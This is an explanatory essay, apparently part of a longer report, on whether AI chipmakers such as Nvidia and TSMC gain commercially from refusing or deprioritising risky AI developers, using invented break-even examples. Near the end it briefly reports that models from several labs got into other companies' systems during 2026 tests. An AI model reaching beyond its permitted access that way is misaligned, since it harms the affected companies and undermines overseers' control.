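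Huang seems to plan far ahead and to consider the risk very low. He has put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, and in October he said the current level of concern about AI wasn't warranted, according to The Business Times. Tying his pay to results over ten years instead of three would hardly change his decisions, because he already owns enough shares to care about long-term results. A successor who planned to retire in three years but took a 2% yearly risk seriously would have a stronger commercial reason to favor safer buyers than Huang does.

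## Whether market structure rewards a supplier for refusing risky buyers

Even a chipmaker that plans far ahead and takes the risk seriously gains nothing by refusing a buyer who then gets equivalent chips from someone else. How much a chipmaker gains from refusing risky buyers depends on its market share, how easily buyers can switch suppliers, whether chips are scarce, and how much it relies on customers whom a refusal might offend.

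### Who supplies the chips and who buys them

Nvidia has a larger share of spending on AI chips than of the computing power they provide. In 2025 analysts commonly put its share of spending at 80–90%. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's own chips provided much of the rest. Nvidia's high prices explain part of the gap. The company keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after paying to make its products, while Google can get a chip it designed itself for much less than Nvidia would charge. Computing power is the better measure here because the danger depends on what developers can train and run.

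Use of cloud companies' own chips is growing quickly. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, and Amazon had by then installed nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips in a cluster for Anthropic. Microsoft and Meta also design AI chips. But Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud and internet companies grew by 71% in the year to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, so these companies seem to be using their own chips alongside Nvidia's rather than in place of them.

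Almost all these designers depend on TSMC. It had about 70% of the world's foundry revenue in 2025, according to the market researcher TrendForce, and is commonly estimated to make around 90% of the most advanced chips.

Nvidia gets much of its revenue from a few direct customers. In the quarter to October 25, 2026, the three largest provided 14%, 11% and 11% of revenue, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026). Over the previous six months, the top three provided 16%, 15% and 13%, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). One customer provided 22% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information*.

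These figures don't show how much Nvidia relies on any one developer or cloud company, because Nvidia doesn't name the customers and some may be manufacturers that build servers for several cloud companies. Nvidia might lose little revenue if it lost one of these manufacturers, since the cloud companies could have another build their servers, but losing a large cloud company could reduce orders from several manufacturers at once.

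### A larger supplier has more influence

In the earlier invented example, favoring safer buyers lowered the yearly probability of a catastrophe by half a percentage point, so a chipmaker could spend up to 1.23% of its annual profit on doing so. Suppose the world's only supplier of AI chips could achieve that reduction. A chipmaker with a tenth of the influence would lower the probability by 0.05 points and would break even at about 0.12% of its profit.

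A smaller chipmaker would probably also have less profit to protect. If it earned a tenth as much as the sole supplier, its break-even cost in dollars would be a hundredth as large. Ten such companies would together have as much to lose as the sole supplier, but because each would decide alone and could free-ride on the others, their combined willingness to spend would be only a tenth of the sole supplier's.

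Nvidia is therefore in a better position than any other designer. With 60% of a sole supplier's influence, its break-even cost would be 0.74% of profit. But a chipmaker's influence can differ from its market share. Google supplies far less of the world's computing power than Nvidia, yet it could slow Anthropic considerably by withholding TPUs. A small supplier could have a lot of influence if the riskiest developer depended on it.

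### Refused buyers can go elsewhere

If the risk falls in proportion to the chips a refused buyer goes without, a buyer that replaces half of the lost chips from another source halves the benefit of refusing it. The break-even cost in the example then drops from 1.23% to 0.61%. If the buyer replaces 90%, the break-even cost is 0.12%, the same as for a chipmaker with a tenth of the influence. For a chipmaker with 60% of the influence whose refused buyers replace half of the lost chips, it is 0.37%.

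A developer that Nvidia refused to supply could most easily get around the refusal by renting Nvidia's chips from a cloud company. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to get cloud companies to refuse the developer too. It could write that into its contracts with small AI clouds, but Microsoft or Amazon would be much less likely to let a supplier choose their customers.

Switching to another designer's chips takes longer. The developer has to adapt software it wrote for Nvidia's chips, and the other supplier may have a queue too. The developer might replace very few chips in the first months and nearly all after two years. Anthropic could switch faster than most developers because it already uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

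The assumption that risk falls in proportion to the missing chips could also be wrong. A developer with half as many chips might train the same model in twice the time. If a refusal only postponed the half-point of risk by a year, the chipmaker would gain one year's discount on its loss, and the break-even cost would be 0.11% instead of 1.23%. The delay might be worth more if researchers used it to find better ways to control AI systems. But testing a model also takes chips, and a developer short of them might cut back on testing before it cut back on training.

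### A shortage makes refusal cheap for a while

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that demand for its chips exceeded supply. A month earlier, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that supply and demand would eventually come into balance, "but not today," according to The Business Times.

Suppose a chipmaker can make 100 chips and has orders for 130. If it turns down an order for five, it can sell those chips to the next buyer at the same price, so the only burden is checking the customer. If orders later fall to 95, the same refusal means selling 90 chips instead of 95.

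Once chips are plentiful, Nvidia could afford to refuse only a small share of its sales. It made an operating profit of $77.5 billion in the quarter to October 25, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). The example's break-even cost, 1.23% of profit, would be about $950 million. Each dollar of lost sales costs Nvidia about 75 cents of profit, so it could give up about $1.3 billion of sales a quarter, or roughly 1% of its revenue. A customer that provides 11% of revenue spends almost ten times that much.

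Nvidia is also working to end the shortage. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity more than tripled between the spring and October of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. As capacity grows, Nvidia gets closer to the point where refusing an order means losing a sale.

Even now, Nvidia isn't free to change the priority of every order. It has been paying more for components without raising prices on orders it had already accepted, and expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% in the following quarter. A company that gives up profit to honor an agreed price would presumably be reluctant to cancel an accepted order over a customer's safety practices. It could more easily apply a safety test to new orders, but those chips might not arrive for many months.

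Refusing a buyer during a shortage can also cost the chipmaker money later. Suppose it turns away a buyer worth 5% of its annual profit, and that buyer moves permanently to another supplier. If the shortage lasts two more years, the chipmaker loses nothing in those years, but then loses 5% of its current annual profit each year from the third year to the tenth. At a discount rate of 10%, those losses are worth about 22% of a year's profit today, or 18 times the break-even cost for one year. Moving the buyer a few places down the queue is much less likely to drive it away for good.

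The argument is therefore weaker once a shortage ends. Refusing a buyer costs the chipmaker more, and it achieves less because the buyer can get chips elsewhere. The table shows this for a chipmaker that has 60% of a sole supplier's influence and refuses a buyer worth 5% of its profit. The replacement rates are invented, and the cost is for one year.

| Market | Chips the buyer replaces | Break-even cost (% of profit) | Actual cost (% of profit) |
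|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage | 20% | 0.59 | Close to 0 |
| Plentiful chips | 80% | 0.15 | 5 |

### Large customers can push back

A customer's power over a supplier depends on how well it could manage without that supplier. Tsoy applies a standard version of this idea to language models, where the fee a business pays depends on what each side would lose if the talks failed. The same reasoning applies to a safety condition. Suppose a customer pays 60 for a chip that is worth 100 to it. With no alternative, the customer gains 40 by buying, so it would accept any condition that cost it less than 40. If it could gain 30 by using a chip of its own design, it would reject any condition that cost it more than 10.

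The largest cloud companies, which are also Nvidia's biggest end customers, have such alternatives in their own chips. On the November earnings call, an analyst asked if Nvidia would accept less profit on each chip to keep these companies from switching. Kress largely avoided the question, according to Tom's Hardware. If Nvidia might have to offer these customers better terms to keep them, adding safety demands would be awkward.

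A chipmaker doesn't need to lose many customers for this to matter. In the example, if favoring safer buyers created a 9% chance of losing a customer worth 14% of profit for one year, the expected loss would equal the break-even cost. Customers might be less offended by a condition that their competitors also had to meet, because it wouldn't put them at a disadvantage.

Nvidia has become less dependent on the largest cloud and internet companies. They provided 69% of its data-center revenue in the quarter to October 2025 and 56% a year later, according to Nvidia's *Q227 Revenue by Market Platform Slides*. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*, reported in August that Kress, Nvidia's CFO, had herself pointed out this change. The other customers include AI clouds and industrial companies, and few of them could design a competitive chip.

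Nvidia could therefore demand more from these smaller customers, but most of them don't train frontier models. Its influence over the AI clouds matters mainly because they rent chips to companies that do train them. Nvidia also has up to $32 billion of conditional agreements with some of these clouds, under which it sells them hardware and can share in their rental income. If one of these clouds turned away a developer, both it and Nvidia could lose rental income.

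### Whether a foundry is better placed

TSMC makes Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips, so a developer that switches from one to another still depends on TSMC. Samsung and Intel also run advanced foundries, but a designer can't quickly move a chip to one of them because it has to redo much of the design for a different manufacturing process. TSMC therefore has less reason than Nvidia to worry that refused buyers will get their chips elsewhere. In the example, the break-even cost is 0.37% of profit for a designer that has 60% of a sole supplier's influence and whose refused buyers replace half their chips. For TSMC, it would be three times as high, at 1.11%, if TSMC had a sole supplier's full influence and refused buyers could replace only 10% of their chips.

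TSMC's weakness is that it often can't tell who will use the chips it makes, as its warning to investors indicates. It produces Nvidia's processors months before they reach a data center, and one batch may end up with dozens of customers. TSMC could refuse to make chips for Nvidia, which would hurt careful and careless developers alike, but it has no practical way to refuse one developer that buys through Nvidia. If this made its choices only a third as effective at reducing risk, its break-even cost would fall to 0.37% and it would lose its advantage over the designer.

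TSMC could instead require every chip designer to check its own customers. This rule would cover all the main designers, so no developer could avoid it by switching from one to another. But TSMC would have to be willing to stop supplying Nvidia, one of its largest customers, if Nvidia refused. A Taiwanese company that tried to decide which American developers got chips would probably also face political trouble in Washington.

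The foundry may learn more about who uses its chips as developers design their own. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was developing a chip with Broadcom. A foundry that makes a chip for a single developer knows who will use it, and can delay that chip without affecting anyone else's. It still wouldn't know whether the developer tests its models properly, and the developer could go back to buying Nvidia's chips.

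### What competition law allows

US competition law generally lets a company choose its customers, even if it has a monopoly. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) but said the right has limits. In an earlier case it discussed, the owner of three ski mountains in Aspen stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The joint ticket had presumably been profitable, so ending it suggested that the larger company was giving up short-term profit to harm a competitor.

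A chipmaker that refused a profitable customer over safety would give up short-term profit. Refusing most customers shouldn't create a legal problem, because they don't compete with the chipmaker. But Google and Amazon are both customers of Nvidia and competitors in chips, and either could claim that safety was an excuse if Nvidia refused them. So could a developer whose rival Nvidia partly owns. Nvidia held $109.7 billion of investments in other companies in October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable, though not all of those companies are customers.

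A chipmaker could protect itself from lawsuits by publishing its safety standard in advance and applying it to every buyer, including the companies it has invested in. It would still have to count the remaining legal risk in *C*, the cost of favoring safer buyers. Competition law elsewhere, including in the European Union, puts more duties on dominant companies, so a refusal that was legal in the US might not be legal everywhere.

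If Nvidia, AMD and Google agreed to refuse the same developers, they would largely prevent those developers from switching to another supplier, but an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer is legally much riskier than one company's decision to do so. Governments could get the same result lawfully by allowing large purchases of advanced chips only when buyers meet safety requirements, as Belfield proposes. No chipmaker would then lose a customer to a less strict competitor, and chipmakers wouldn't need a commercial reason to refuse risky buyers because the law would require it.

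### Whether moving chips between developers lowers the risk

All these calculations assume that the refused chips would have been more dangerous with the refused buyer than with whoever gets them instead. During a shortage, other buyers will take those chips. Nvidia says its largest cloud customers had their first Vera Rubin systems running in about a month, so another developer could soon be using them.

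Suppose two developers have 50 chips each. One creates a 1.5% chance of a catastrophe each year and the other a 0.5% chance, and each developer's risk is proportional to its chips. To lower the total risk by half a percentage point, as in the example, the chipmaker would have to move 25 chips from the careless developer to the careful one. That is a quarter of all the chips in the market, even though the careless developer is three times as dangerous with the same number of chips. If it were only 20% more dangerous and the total risk were still 2%, moving 25 chips would lower the total risk by 0.09 points, and the break-even cost would be 0.22% of profit instead of 1.23%. Half a point is therefore a generous assumption for a measure as mild as changing the order in which buyers get chips.

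The chipmaker also has to know which developer is safer. If it picked the wrong one, the same move would raise the risk by half a point. A chipmaker that picked correctly 75% of the time would lower the risk by a quarter of a point on average, and its break-even cost would be 0.61%. The break-even cost would fall to 0.25% at 60% accuracy, and at 50% the policy would be worthless.

Chipmakers could find it hard to rank buyers by risk. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all got into other companies' systems during tests, and a developer with no reported incidents might not have looked for any.

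If a chipmaker refused all three, the next developers in the queue might have weaker models and less experience in containing them. The refused developers' customers and researchers could also move to those companies. The refusal could still be an improvement if the weaker developers were years behind, because dangerous abilities would take longer to appear. If they were only months behind, the chipmaker might have helped less careful companies catch up.

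Favoring one careful developer could also help by giving it enough of a lead to delay a release for more testing. A developer with a rival close behind may feel it can't wait. But the developers that fall behind might take less care in order to catch up, and the leader might use its extra chips to move faster instead of more carefully.

A chipmaker could avoid much of this guesswork by asking every large buyer to meet the same condition, such as letting outside evaluators test the buyer's most capable models before release. It would then only need to check whether a developer had met the condition, rather than judge which developer was safest. If a developer changed its practices to keep its access to chips, the risk could fall without the chipmaker redirecting any chips to other buyers. Huang's statement that he would talk to an unsafe developer before cutting it off is compatible with this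 approach.
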